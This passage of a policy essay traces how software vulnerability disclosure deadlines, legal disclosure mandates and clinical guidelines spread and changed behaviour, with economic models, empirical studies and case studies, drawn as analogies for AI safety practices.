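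Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, tried to make the practice an official document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Chris Wysopal had already contributed to the first version of RFPolicy under the name Weld Pond. The draft allowed 30 days between the report and publication, and let researchers publish if the vendor wasn't responsive enough. Christey (2002) defended the 30 days on Bugtraq but admitted that there weren't good statistics on how long vendors needed. The draft expired in October 2002. That December, Christey explained that he and Wysopal had withdrawn it because many people in the IETF's security group doubted that the IETF should be adopting "human practices" at all.

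Researchers therefore kept setting their own deadlines over vendors' objections. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher who worked at Google, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Talks Security Vulnerability Disclosure*. A month later, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced the older term "responsible disclosure", which had implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. The change was mostly in the name, because Microsoft still thought that details should come out before a fix only if attacks were under way, and that the researcher should coordinate with the vendor even then.

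ISO and IEC published their standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, in February 2014. Google announced Project Zero that July. Its researchers look for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's own, and give every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details.

| Year | Rule | Time allowed | If the vendor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | RFPolicy | 5 working days to reply | The researcher may publish |
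| 2000 | CERT/CC policy | 45 days to fix | CERT/CC publishes, without exploit code |
| 2002 | IETF draft (expired) | 30 days | The researcher may publish |
| 2010 | Microsoft's version | No fixed limit | Details stay private unless attacks begin |
| 2014 | ISO/IEC 29147 | Set by each vendor or researcher | No penalty, since the standard is voluntary |
| 2014 | Project Zero | 90 days to fix | Project Zero publishes |

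### How the penalty works

Project Zero's procedure is the most fully documented. Google Project Zero (2019) describes it in a policy document that the team last updated in July 2025:

1. A researcher sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw, with a notice that the 90 days have begun. Only Project Zero's staff and the vendor can read the details.
2. If the vendor releases a fix in time, Project Zero waits until 30 days after the release before publishing, so that users can install it.
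3. If the vendor commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline, Project Zero may wait for it.
4. Otherwise it opens the report to the public on day 90 and labels it "Deadline-Exceeded".

If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero treats the report as an ordinary bug and publishes it immediately. If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets seven days to fix it before Project Zero publishes.

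None of these steps requires the vendor's consent. The vendor can stop publication only by persuading the researcher or threatening a lawsuit.

### Why a deadline brings the patch forward

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses an economic model to show that vendors have a reason to delay patches. A quick patch is expensive because engineers have to drop other work, while a slow one leaves customers exposed for longer. The vendor pays the full cost of the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses, for instance through lost sales, so it normally waits longer than would be best overall.

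As a hypothetical example, suppose that a patch released on day *t* costs the vendor $81 million divided by *t*, which is $900,000 on day 90 and $450,000 on day 180. Until the flaw becomes public, the few attackers who know of it cost customers $10,000 a day, and the vendor bears a quarter of that, or $2,500. Waiting one more day saves the vendor about $81 million divided by *t* squared. That saving falls to $2,500 by day 180, so the vendor patches then. If it had to bear all the losses, it would patch on day 90, when waiting another day would save $10,000 and cost $10,000.

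If a researcher will publish the flaw on day 90, every attacker can read about it from then on. Customers then lose $100,000 a day, and the vendor bears $25,000 of that. Waiting past day 90 would save the vendor only $10,000 a day, so it patches on the deadline.

A 45-day deadline works less well. On day 45, waiting another day still saves the vendor $40,000 and costs it only $25,000. The vendor therefore patches on about day 57, so attackers can learn of the flaw about twelve days before a fix is available.

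| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of the patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 180 | $0.45m | $1.80m | $2.25m |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $0.90m | $0.90m | $1.80m |
| 45 days | Day 57 | $1.42m | $1.65m | $3.07m |

With these numbers, the short deadline leads to the fastest patch but the worst result. The ranking depends on how much damage publication does, which nobody knows in advance for a particular flaw. That may be why researchers have set such different deadlines.

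Arora, Telang and Xu also conclude that giving a vendor longer doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature, whoever sets the deadline can shorten it. But these workarounds can raise the total cost, because the users who can protect themselves impose costs on those who can't.

### Did vendors patch faster?

The best-known test came from an overlapping group of researchers. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq. They estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. They also estimated that, at any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet patched was 137% more likely to do so if the flaw was public. This means that vendors patched faster,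 not that they eventually fixed more than twice as many flaws.

The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), puts the effect at nearly two and a half times, almost the same as the earlier figure, and reports consistent results from a second public data set. In both versions, vendors were slower to fix flaws that hadn't gone through CERT/CC. The 2006 paper suggests that the centre's close contacts with vendors and its analysis of the flaws might explain this. If so, part of the apparent effect of threatening disclosure came from CERT/CC's skill as an intermediary.

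The estimates are fragile because researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. A 2016 Shape of Code blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, reanalysed the group's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. Without adjustments, the public flaws went unpatched for longer than the private ones. The blogger suspected that researchers kept the most dangerous flaws private and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that private flaws took 35% longer to patch on average. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws but only 13% for severe ones, where it would matter most. A revised model raised the average to 63%.

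The blogger may have read this result backwards, in which case it would count against Arora and colleagues' finding rather than support it. In the kind of model used, a positive coefficient means that the patch comes sooner. The published output shows a positive coefficient for open-source vendors, who did patch sooner, and the 35% also rests on a positive net figure for private flaws. Unless the blogger coded that variable the other way round, the reanalysis suggests that vendors fixed private flaws faster. By the blogger's own account, the model also fitted the data poorly. The 2010 study is better evidence, but the reanalysis is a reason not to rely on an exact figure such as 29 days.

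By late July 2025, Project Zero had counted 1,927 flaws since 13 February 2015, when the grace period began. Vendors had fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the 14 extra days. Project Zero had published the other 60 without a fix. Subtracting these figures from Project Zero's totals for its whole history gives the figures for the months before the grace period.

| Period | Flaws | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the grace period | Published unfixed |
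|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 February 2015 | 204 | 169 (83%) | Not available | 35 (17%) |
| Since then | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |

The share of flaws that Project Zero published unfixed fell from 17% to 3%, but about as many vendors missed the 90-day deadline as before. The grace period gave most of the late vendors enough time to release a fix before publication.

A better comparison is with the period before 2014, when Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero gives no count for those years, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But it reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often.

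The 97% success rate also overstates how well the system as a whole works, because some vendors handled Project Zero's reports before other people's. Project Zero acknowledges this and hopes vendors will stop once more researchers set deadlines. Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen found in *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) that a researcher without Google's name gets a different reception. They read all 4,867 entries in a public exploit database that mentioned contacting or disclosing, most of them from the late 2000s and early 2010s.

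Where the entries gave dates, researchers waited a median of 34 days before publishing, and vendors who replied usually did so within about a day. But many vendors never replied, and some never released a patch, even after publication. Those who explained why often said that they no longer supported the product, had no time, or didn't consider the problem a flaw. One said the reported problems were deliberate design decisions that customers had wanted.

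The model can account for some of these vendors. If the vendor in the example bore 5% of its customers' losses instead of 25%, it would patch on about day 402 without a deadline and on day 127 with a 90-day one. Publication would still help, but the vendor would miss the deadline by five weeks. A vendor whose customers can't leave, or have already left, would lose even less by patching late.

### Does publication put users at risk?

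Vendors objected from the start that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, and Microsoft repeated the point when it renamed the practice. The objection is clearly right about some flaws. A researcher who publishes an unfixed flaw on day 90 deliberately puts blameless users at risk to pressure the company that failed to fix it.

Project Zero's first answer is that secrecy also exposes users. Its researchers regularly report a flaw and later learn that attackers had already found or bought it. A vendor may wrongly believe that nobody else knows about a flaw, and so see no reason to hurry.

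Project Zero's second answer is that a published report gives attackers little help. Breaking into a modern device usually takes several flaws used in sequence, and Project Zero typically publishes one of them. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found a substitute for the published flaw. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline. Project Zero says it sees no substantial difference in how often opportunistic attackers reuse flaws published before a patch and flaws published after one.

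That argument is sound for the kind of flaw Project Zero looks for, but weaker for other kinds. Project Zero itself says that some attackers wait for published flaws that need little extra work. All the entries that Ruohonen and colleagues read came with demonstration code, and many concerned web software, where flaws are often simpler. The argument also depends on skilled attackers being scarce, and AI models that can find and exploit flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, presumably make them less scarce.

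CERT/CC deals with the objection case by case. Its guidance on timing lists reasons to delay disclosure, including a vendor that is making progress in good faith and flaws that affect safety-critical systems. CERT/CC also advises researchers "Don't tease", because knowing that a flaw exists in some feature can be enough for a skilled person to find it. Since 2025, Project Zero has done something close to teasing. Within a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor, it announces that it has done so, without giving technical details. It hopes this will help companies that build on the vendor's software to prepare, and thinks the announcement is too vague to be of real use to an attacker.

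### Rules that spread as text

Researchers adopted disclosure deadlines largely by copying one another's wording. Rain Forest Puppy received more than 400 suggestions for the second version of RFPolicy, let anyone modify, republish or sell it, and supplied a paragraph that researchers could paste into their first email to a vendor. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* now provides sentences in which researchers fill in the number of days and choose between "should" and "must".

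Companies changed the disclosure rules they borrowed. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), the security firm modzero threatens to publish after 90 days, as Project Zero does, but it publishes immediately if the vendor ignores several messages in the first 14 days. MDSec's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats 90 days as a guideline, and MDSec waits for the fix as long as the vendor keeps in touch and agrees a suitable timeline.

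Vendors had a threat of their own, which was to sue. Testing someone else's system can break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and Ruohonen and colleagues note that vendors historically threatened researchers who came forward. A safe harbour is a vendor's public promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* traces the standard wording through several organisations:

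- In July 2014 Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, and the law firm CipherLaw released a free template with a promise to "Not pursue or support any legal action" over research that followed the guidelines.
- In March 2018 Dropbox went further and declared such research "authorized" under the CFAA. It also promised to say so if somebody else sued the researcher.
- Eight days later a set of templates based on the work of Amit Elazari, a legal scholar, appeared online. It reused the idea of authorisation, named more laws, and credited both Dropbox and guidance from the US Department of Justice.
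- In August 2018 Bugcrowd and Elazari launched disclose.io, which merged the three texts. The project later put its terms in the public domain.

This is much better evidence of copying than similar headings in two safety frameworks, because the people involved named their sources. Even so, according to the history, similar phrases might just be ordinary legal language. It is also unclear how many vendors adopted the terms. The disclose.io directory listed 426 organisations in December 2018, but a listing only shows that an organisation has a reporting programme. In November 2020 the directory grew from 981 entries to 3,524 in one update, because software had started adding entries automatically.

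A vendor's promise of safe harbour binds only that vendor, so a prosecutor or another company can still take legal action against a researcher. But the promise did remove one reason for researchers to publish anonymously without telling the vendor first.

### An enforcer the vendors did not control

Researchers learned from each other, through mailing lists and shared templates, to wait before publishing vulnerabilities. Vendors began answering researchers' emails and patching on time because someone was going to publish the vulnerabilities. DiMaggio and Powell would probably call the pressure on vendors coercive, although no state was involved.

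Security researchers could enforce disclosure rules without formal authority because they had information that vendors wanted kept quiet and dealt with the same vendors repeatedly. CERT/CC warns vendors that the disclosure game "is played over and over, by players who share knowledge between rounds". A company that treats one researcher badly may hear about the next flaw only when the public does.

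A self-appointed enforcer can have interests of its own. Google competes with many of the companies whose flaws Project Zero publishes, and it decides who gets extra time. It says it holds its own products to the same process, and it lists its exceptions, which came to ten in 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors used throughout the industry, for which it allowed 216 days. Outsiders can check such a list for favouritism, which they couldn't do if each researcher negotiated in private.

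Publication works as a penalty only if someone outside the company can find the problem. Anyone with an account can look for ways around a released chatbot's safeguards, but an accident inside a developer's test environment stays hidden unless the developer reports it, an employee speaks up, or the victim notices, as Hugging Face did.

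## What changed when vulnerability disclosure became a legal duty

By 2020 large software companies were used to strangers reporting security flaws to them, but most government bodies, and many big companies in other industries, had no published address for such reports. Authorities in the United States and Europe have since made parts of the process compulsory. None of these duties relies on researchers threatening to publish an unfixed flaw, and in Belgium a person who finds a flaw needs permission from the national response team to make it public (Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, 2023).

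### What the laws require

| Duty | Who must comply | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 20-01, US | Civilian federal agencies | Publish a disclosure policy, handle reports, send in figures | September 2020, in stages to September 2022 |
| Government security baseline, Netherlands | All levels of government | Publish and carry out a disclosure procedure | In force by 2022 |
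| NIS2 directive, EU | Organisations in important sectors, through national laws | Manage security risks, which may include having a channel for reports | National laws due October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, EU: reporting | Makers of connected products | Tell authorities about exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, EU: the rest | Makers of connected products | Meet security requirements and run a disclosure process | 11 December 2027 |

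NIS2 binds member states, each of which has to write it into national law, while the Cyber Resilience Act applies directly to companies.

The Act's reporting duty covers only part of what security researchers mean by disclosure. A manufacturer must notify the authorities when attackers are already using a flaw in its product, but it doesn't have to notify anyone when a researcher privately reports a flaw that nobody has exploited. The duty to run a disclosure process takes effect in December 2027, and the draft that van Hove and colleagues read set no time limit for handling reports.

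The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CRA reporting obligations* that the reporting duty applies no matter when a product went on sale, even if its maker no longer supports it. But makers don't have to search their old products for flaws, so a company that never looks will have little to report unless somebody tells it about a flaw.

Manufacturers are supposed to report through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission said the site would be working by 11 September, but it wasn't yet live at the end of June, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026). *Get Ready* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, suggests that the duty may increase the pressure on companies to fix flaws. The duty is less than three months old, so it is too soon to tell whether it has.

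### How American agencies adopted disclosure policies

The US government recommended disclosure policies for years before it required them. The Justice Department published a framework for them in 2017, and the White House's cyber strategy endorsed them in 2018. Still, according to PubKGroup's *DHS is Mulling an Order*, fewer than ten civilian agencies had such a policy when officials began drafting an order requiring them, although these programmes were already common in private companies.

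The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian agencies' computers, issued BOD 20-01 on 2 September 2020. CISA (2020) said a formal policy would tell the public where to send a report and what kinds of testing an agency allowed. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020) sets out the timetable in the directive and in a White House budget office memorandum issued the same day:

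1. By 1 March 2021, each agency had to publish a policy.
2. By 30 May 2021, it had to extend the policy to at least one more system that people could reach over the internet.
3. From 1 June 2021, it had to report every quarter on the flaws people had sent in and what it had done about them.
4. By 2 September 2022, the policy had to cover every internet-accessible system.

The memorandum also told agencies to include a safe harbour authorising good-faith research, as Dropbox had done voluntarily in 2018. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* supplied the wording and strongly recommended that agencies keep its section on authorisation. Every agency had to publish its policy at the same path on its main website, so anyone could check whether it existed by typing an address. In July 2021 CISA launched a shared website for receiving reports, which it built with the contractors Bugcrowd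 and EnDyna, according to its *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023).

FedScoop's *CISA still working with some agencies to fully follow federal vulnerability disclosure* reported that all 101 agencies covered by the directive had published a policy by about August 2023. Several years of recommendations had produced fewer than ten policies, so the increase in three years would be hard to explain without the order.

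Implementation was slower. Almost a year after the deadline, more than 93% of the agencies had brought all their systems into scope. A GitHub list of agencies' policies, *vdp in fceb*, includes a warning that a listed policy may not meet the directive's requirements.

There is some evidence that agencies used the reports. Through the end of 2022, people sent 4,091 different reports through the shared website, and 1,330 of them described valid flaws, according to SC Media's *CISA public researchers tipped feds to 1300 valid vulnerabilities last year*. Agencies had fixed 1,119 of those flaws, or 84%, in an average of 38 days. That is slightly faster than the 45 days CERT/CC gives vendors, though the average presumably leaves out flaws that were still open. The figures cover only the 40 agency programmes on the shared site, and there is no earlier record to compare them with because most agencies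 previously had no policy under which to count reports.

### German companies and a law that had not arrived

Many large companies in Germany set up ways to report security flaws before any German law on NIS2 required them to. In *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025) searched the websites of the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main stock index, in spring 2023 and again in January 2025. They looked for a disclosure programme, meaning published rules for testing and reporting, and for security.txt, a text file that lists a security contact and is kept in a standard place on a website.

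| Companies with | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A disclosure programme | 19 | 29 |
| A security.txt file | 10 | 35 |
| At least one of the two | 20 (50%) | 37 (92.5%) |

The rise from 50% to 92.5% includes companies that only posted a file with a contact address. Of the 17 companies that had neither this file nor a disclosure programme in 2023 but had at least one of them in 2025, seven had only the file. The share of companies with a disclosure programme, which takes staff and money, rose from 47.5% to 72.5%.

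Germany hadn't yet written NIS2 into national law at either date, although the EU's deadline for doing so passed between them. The timing fits companies preparing for the law early, but there is little evidence that they acted because of it. Neef and colleagues sent questionnaires to all the companies by email, and in 2023 also by post, but only eight (20%) answered. Six mentioned better security as a benefit, three mentioned trust or reputation, and two mentioned the law.

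One of those two had started its programme more than eleven years earlier, so a directive adopted in 2022 can't have been the reason. The other was still building its programme and wrote that "The primary goal is to comply with legal requirements", naming both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. It had put up a security.txt file in the meantime. This is a clear case of a company acting in anticipation of a legal duty, but it is only one company. Neef and colleagues conclude that writing the EU's rules into national law quickly appears to be the most effective motivator, but eight answers are too few to support that.

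The security.txt file would probably have spread without the legal duty, because the format became a published standard only in 2022, a year before the first count. The researchers say their own letters may also have prompted some companies to adopt it. Since they studied only companies subject to EU law, they can't separate the effects of the law, the new standard and the letters.

The 2023 survey also showed why a published contact matters. Where a company listed no security address, the researchers wrote to the conventional one, "security@" followed by its domain, and 12 of those 26 emails bounced. Four of the five companies that completed that year's questionnaire did so through security addresses the researchers had found on their websites.

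### A real flaw in Dutch and Belgian local government

Counting policies doesn't show what happens when somebody uses them. Van Hove and colleagues tested this by reporting a flaw that let strangers send email in the name of a public body. It worked like this:

1. A municipality authorises its web host's mail servers to send email on its behalf.
2. The same servers send email for the host's other customers.
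3. If the host doesn't check which customer is sending, any of them can write as the municipality, and the message passes the usual checks for forged email.

The researchers found that 114 of the 342 Dutch municipalities and six of the twelve ministries were vulnerable. In Belgium, at least 45 of the 581 municipalities were vulnerable.

In the Netherlands, 16 of the first 37 emails to municipalities got a reply (43%). Fewer than 16 people wrote back, because some municipalities share an IT department. In Belgium, the researchers sent 48 emails to municipalities and provinces and received one reply in six months, which led to no action.

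Van Hove and colleagues believe that Dutch policy helped produce this large difference. Dutch public bodies had to have a disclosure procedure, and the national cybersecurity centre had been promoting the idea since 2013. But Dutch bodies, unlike Belgian ones, also had to secure their email to a set standard, so a report about forged email concerned a rule they already had to follow. The researchers also suggest that a reporter of the same nationality may get a better reception, and this reporter was in the Dutch civil registry.

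A later round of reports allows a comparison within the Netherlands. TOPdesk, whose software many municipalities use to manage service requests, had a similar weakness. Each municipality could fix this itself, either by asking TOPdesk to restrict the use of its domain or by sending the email through its own server. In February 2023 the researchers explained this to the 89 affected municipalities, then monitored them for at least 90 days. They also used freedom-of-information requests to get each municipality's disclosure policy. One municipality had since ceased to exist, leaving 88.

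Of the 88 municipalities, 44 had the policy that the baseline required. Just under 40% of those solved the problem, compared with under 30% of the other 44. These percentages work out to about 17 municipalities with a policy and 12 or 13 without one, a gap of four or five. If policies made no difference, a gap this big would still occur by chance at least a quarter of the time.

Even a larger gap might not be causal, because a municipality with a competent security officer is more likely both to write a policy and to fix a flaw. The municipalities without a policy also weren't a clean comparison group, since many had heard of disclosure policies and some passed the message to the right person anyway. If the national requirement raised awareness among municipalities that never complied with it, comparing the two groups would understate its effect.

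Many of the policies were also poor. Almost all of the 44 came from a template supplied by the municipalities' joint security service, and van Hove and colleagues worry that adopting it could become a "box-ticking" exercise. Among organisations whose guidelines promised an answer by some date, more than half missed it. The researchers came across several reporting channels that couldn't have worked:

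- One municipality linked to a reporting form that no longer existed.
- Another required people to log in with a Dutch government ID, which shut out foreigners.
- Another gave an email address that nobody outside the organisation could write to.

Eleven municipalities also looked up the reporter in the national civil registry around the time of the disclosure, and in nine cases they retrieved the reporter's parents' records too. Most of the eleven didn't know they had done it. According to van Hove and colleagues, people who report flaws say that demands for personal data strongly affect whether they report at all.

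The joint security service told the researchers it would pass on their original warning, but three and a half months later no municipality had received it. The Dutch national response team confirmed the flaw but didn't consider it a security problem, so it did nothing further. When the researchers wrote directly to the organisations it covered, some thanked them and fixed the flaw.

### The American list of exploited flaws

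Researchers' deadlines apply to the vendor that writes a patch, but the patch doesn't protect anyone until the organisations that run the software install it. In November 2021, CISA's directive BOD 22-01 created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used, and ordered federal agencies to fix each one by a given date. Agencies had to report their progress, but the directive didn't penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Companies didn't have to act on the list.

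Bitsight, a cybersecurity ratings company, found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw on CISA's list and 621 days to fix one that wasn't. This difference doesn't show that the list made fixes faster, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using, which any sensible security team would fix first. The figures could look the same even if every organisation had ignored the list.

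The comparison is also little evidence of the effect of legal force, because most organisations aren't federal agencies and had no duty to act. If the list sped them up, it did so by identifying which flaws mattered. A better test of the mandate would compare how quickly agencies and similar private organisations fixed the same listed flaw, starting from the same day.

Newer figures are less encouraging. In CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA officials cite a Verizon report that found organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. That is so far below Bitsight's 174 days that the two companies must be measuring different things, so the difference doesn't show an improvement. The officials said that AI was helping both researchers and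 attackers find flaws faster, and that defenders were already struggling to keep up.

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced its deadlines with a new directive, BOD 26-04. CISA (2026) described it as harmonising and improving BOD 22-01 and an earlier directive on flaws in internet-facing systems, BOD 19-02. The directive's text, reprinted in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, revokes both but keeps the catalogue. It doesn't revoke BOD 20-01, so agencies still need a disclosure policy.

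Under the new directive, the time allowed for a fix depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw on the list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

If the first three answers are yes and the last is total control, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. An agency can leave some of the least urgent flaws until the system's next major upgrade. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws needed fixing in three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

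Agencies must start meeting these deadlines on 7 December 2026. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. CISA has to review the deadlines every year and report unresolved problems to senior officials, but CyberScoop doesn't mention any penalty for agencies that miss the deadlines.

The directive also reaches some private companies through certification. From the same date, FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, will require providers to follow its own matching rules for handling flaws (FedRAMP, 2026). A cloud company that wants to keep its certificate therefore has a reason to comply, even though CISA can't give it orders.

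### Why policies came faster than fixes

Mandates got many organisations to publish disclosure policies quickly, but were much less reliable at getting them to fix reported flaws. This is partly because CISA could see at once whether an agency had published a policy, and it has a team that follows up on its directives. Dutch municipalities also had a template, but only half had used it, and very few evaluated their policies. The researchers' freedom-of-information request prompted several municipalities without a policy to start writing one. The comparison is imperfect because the American agencies all belong to one executive branch, while Dutch municipalities are separate governments.

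All 114 municipalities that the researchers contacted with freedom-of-information requests replied within ten weeks, so they could answer outsiders when they had to. Such requests follow a legal process and go to staff who are used to handling them, while a security report may arrive at a reception desk where nobody knows what it is.

A duty can also fall on an organisation that can't fix the problem. Dutch public bodies had to secure their email, but unless they switched web hosts, only the host could fix the original flaw. The researchers reported it to the hosts first. One started blocking forged email. Six didn't fix the flaw, and most of those either didn't reply or called it intended behaviour. Only one municipal administrator persuaded a host to change. The Cyber Resilience Act puts its duties on product makers, which should help where the maker is the one who can fix the flaw.

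Van Hove and colleagues recommend that someone outside the organisation regularly test whether its reporting process works. An organisation with a broken form receives no reports, which from the inside looks the same as having no flaws.

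## How clinical guidelines spread through colleagues, feedback and journals

Doctors, like the Dutch municipalities, often don't follow good written policies that are available to them. In medicine these policies are usually clinical guidelines, in which a professional society or health agency uses research to recommend how to test or treat patients with a particular condition. Doctors can usually depart from a guideline without breaking the law. Researchers have run hundreds of trials of ways to get doctors to follow guidelines, so the evidence on what works is much better for doctors than for AI developers or software vendors.

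### Why publishing a guideline changes so little

In 2003 Elizabeth McGlynn and her colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared adults' medical records with 439 indicators of good care. Patients had received about 55% of the recommended care. The figure ranged from about 79% for cataracts to about 11% for alcohol dependence.

The problem is older than modern guidelines. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) describes a 1950s study whose researchers spent about three days with each of 88 general practitioners in North Carolina. Two thirds of the doctors gave antibiotics to every patient with a respiratory infection without trying to find out whether it was viral, even though antibiotics don't work against viruses.

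Sending doctors a guideline rarely closes such a gap. *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices*, a review of trials about scans and X-rays, doesn't count handing out guidelines as an active intervention, because this is rarely associated with measurable change. A doctor may never read the guideline, may disagree with it, or may forget it by the time a relevant patient arrives six months later.

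Grimshaw, Thomas and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of guideline dissemination and implementation strategies*, interviewed people working in British primary and hospital care. The interviewees generally thought their organisations could afford to spread guidelines only by sending out educational materials and holding short lunchtime meetings.

### Did doctors copy each other?

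The classic evidence that doctors learn new treatments from colleagues comes from *Medical Innovation* (1966), by the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel. The book traces how doctors adopted tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. The team interviewed 228 doctors in four small Illinois cities and asked each to name up to three colleagues they discussed medicine with and up to three they went to for advice. The team also searched prescription records to find out when 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. Sociologists came to treat the study as proof that innovations pass from person to person, which they call social contagion.

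Van den Bulte and Lilien noted that the analysis left out advertising. The project had begun with a marketing question from the drug company Pfizer, but Coleman later recalled, "I never saw the communities." Lederle had planned about two mailings a week to every doctor in the United States during tetracycline's first year, along with sales visits and 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Tetracycline also had fewer side effects than its three main rivals and cost patients the same, so doctors had little reason to wait for a colleague's opinion.

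The reanalysis used a hazard model, a form of the event-history analysis that Edelman applied to personnel practices. It worked like this:

1. For each of 17 months, Van den Bulte and Lilien took the doctors who hadn't yet prescribed tetracycline.
2. For each doctor, they calculated the share of relevant colleagues who had already prescribed it by the month before.
3. They added the doctor's own characteristics, such as years since graduation and the number of journals received.
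4. They estimated how much each factor raised or lowered the odds of a first prescription that month.
5. They repeated the estimate with a measure of advertising included.

They counted the advertising pages in three magazines that many doctors read, and assumed that the effect of old advertisements faded by a quarter each month. Each month's total is therefore the new pages plus 0.75 times the previous month's total. A hundred pages in January would still count as 75 in February and about 56 in March.

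They measured peer influence separately for the colleagues a doctor talked to and for doctors with similar contacts, whom a doctor might copy to avoid losing status. For each, they used both their own figures and figures the sociologist Ronald Burt had compiled earlier. This table converts their results into odds ratios. A value of 2 means that a doctor whose relevant colleagues had all adopted had twice the odds of adopting that month as a doctor whose colleagues hadn't.

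| Measure of peer influence | Without advertising in the model | With advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues the doctor talked to | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| The same, Burt's figures | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Doctors with similar contacts | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| The same, Burt's figures | 2.2 | 1.0 |

No value in the last column differs from 1 by more than chance could explain. Lederle's advertising had a clear effect, and a model with advertising but no peer influence fitted the data about as well as one with both. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, had already concluded from the same data that contagion was not the dominant factor.

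This result has a weakness too, because the analysis uses the same advertising figure for every doctor in a given month. The apparent effect of advertising could therefore come from anything else that grew during 1954, including the drug's general reputation. The figure also rose almost in step with the number of doctors who had adopted the drug, which makes the effects of advertising and contagion hard to separate, and sociologists still disagree about these data. The better evidence against contagion is that, within any one month, doctors with more colleagues who had adopted the drug weren't detectably quicker to adopt it, as two earlier reanalyses had also found.

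The doctors' accounts suggest that colleagues had some influence late in the adoption process. Among 87 adopters, 52% said they first heard of tetracycline from a sales representative and 10% from a colleague. But for 28% a colleague was the last source they consulted before adopting, compared with 5% for a sales representative. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their model could have missed a modest effect like this because it doesn't distinguish hearing about a drug from deciding to use it. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a later study of doctors in Manhattan, measured marketing and peer influence together and found that both affected adoption. It estimated the extra effect of marketing through peers at about 11%.

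### The trouble with adoption curves

When people copy each other, adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as there are more people to copy, and levels off when few people are left to adopt. But an S-shaped curve alone doesn't prove that people copied each other.

But suppose that a drug's price falls by $20 a year from $90 to $10, and that the most each doctor would pay follows a bell curve with an average of $50 and a standard deviation of $20. The share of doctors who buy is about 2% at $90, 16% at $70, 50% at $50, 84% at $30 and 98% at $10. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, although no doctor knows what any other has done. Van den Bulte and Lilien also quote Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They are responding to the rain, but a researcher who recorded only the umbrellas might conclude that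 they were imitating one another.

The shape of an adoption curve can still be informative if researchers already know how an industry behaves. *Modeling Diffusion of Many Innovations via Multilevel Diffusion Curves* examined when radio stations began playing 534 pop singles. Stations ordinarily imitate each other, which produces an S-shaped curve. Bribes from record companies can get many stations to play a song at once, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens. The researchers could check their method against songs with a documented history of bribery.

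Nobody has a comparable set of known cases for AI safety practices. To separate the effect of imitation from that of METR's advice or the Seoul deadline, a researcher would need to know who had pressed each company and when. Even then, twelve developers are probably too few for a hazard model.

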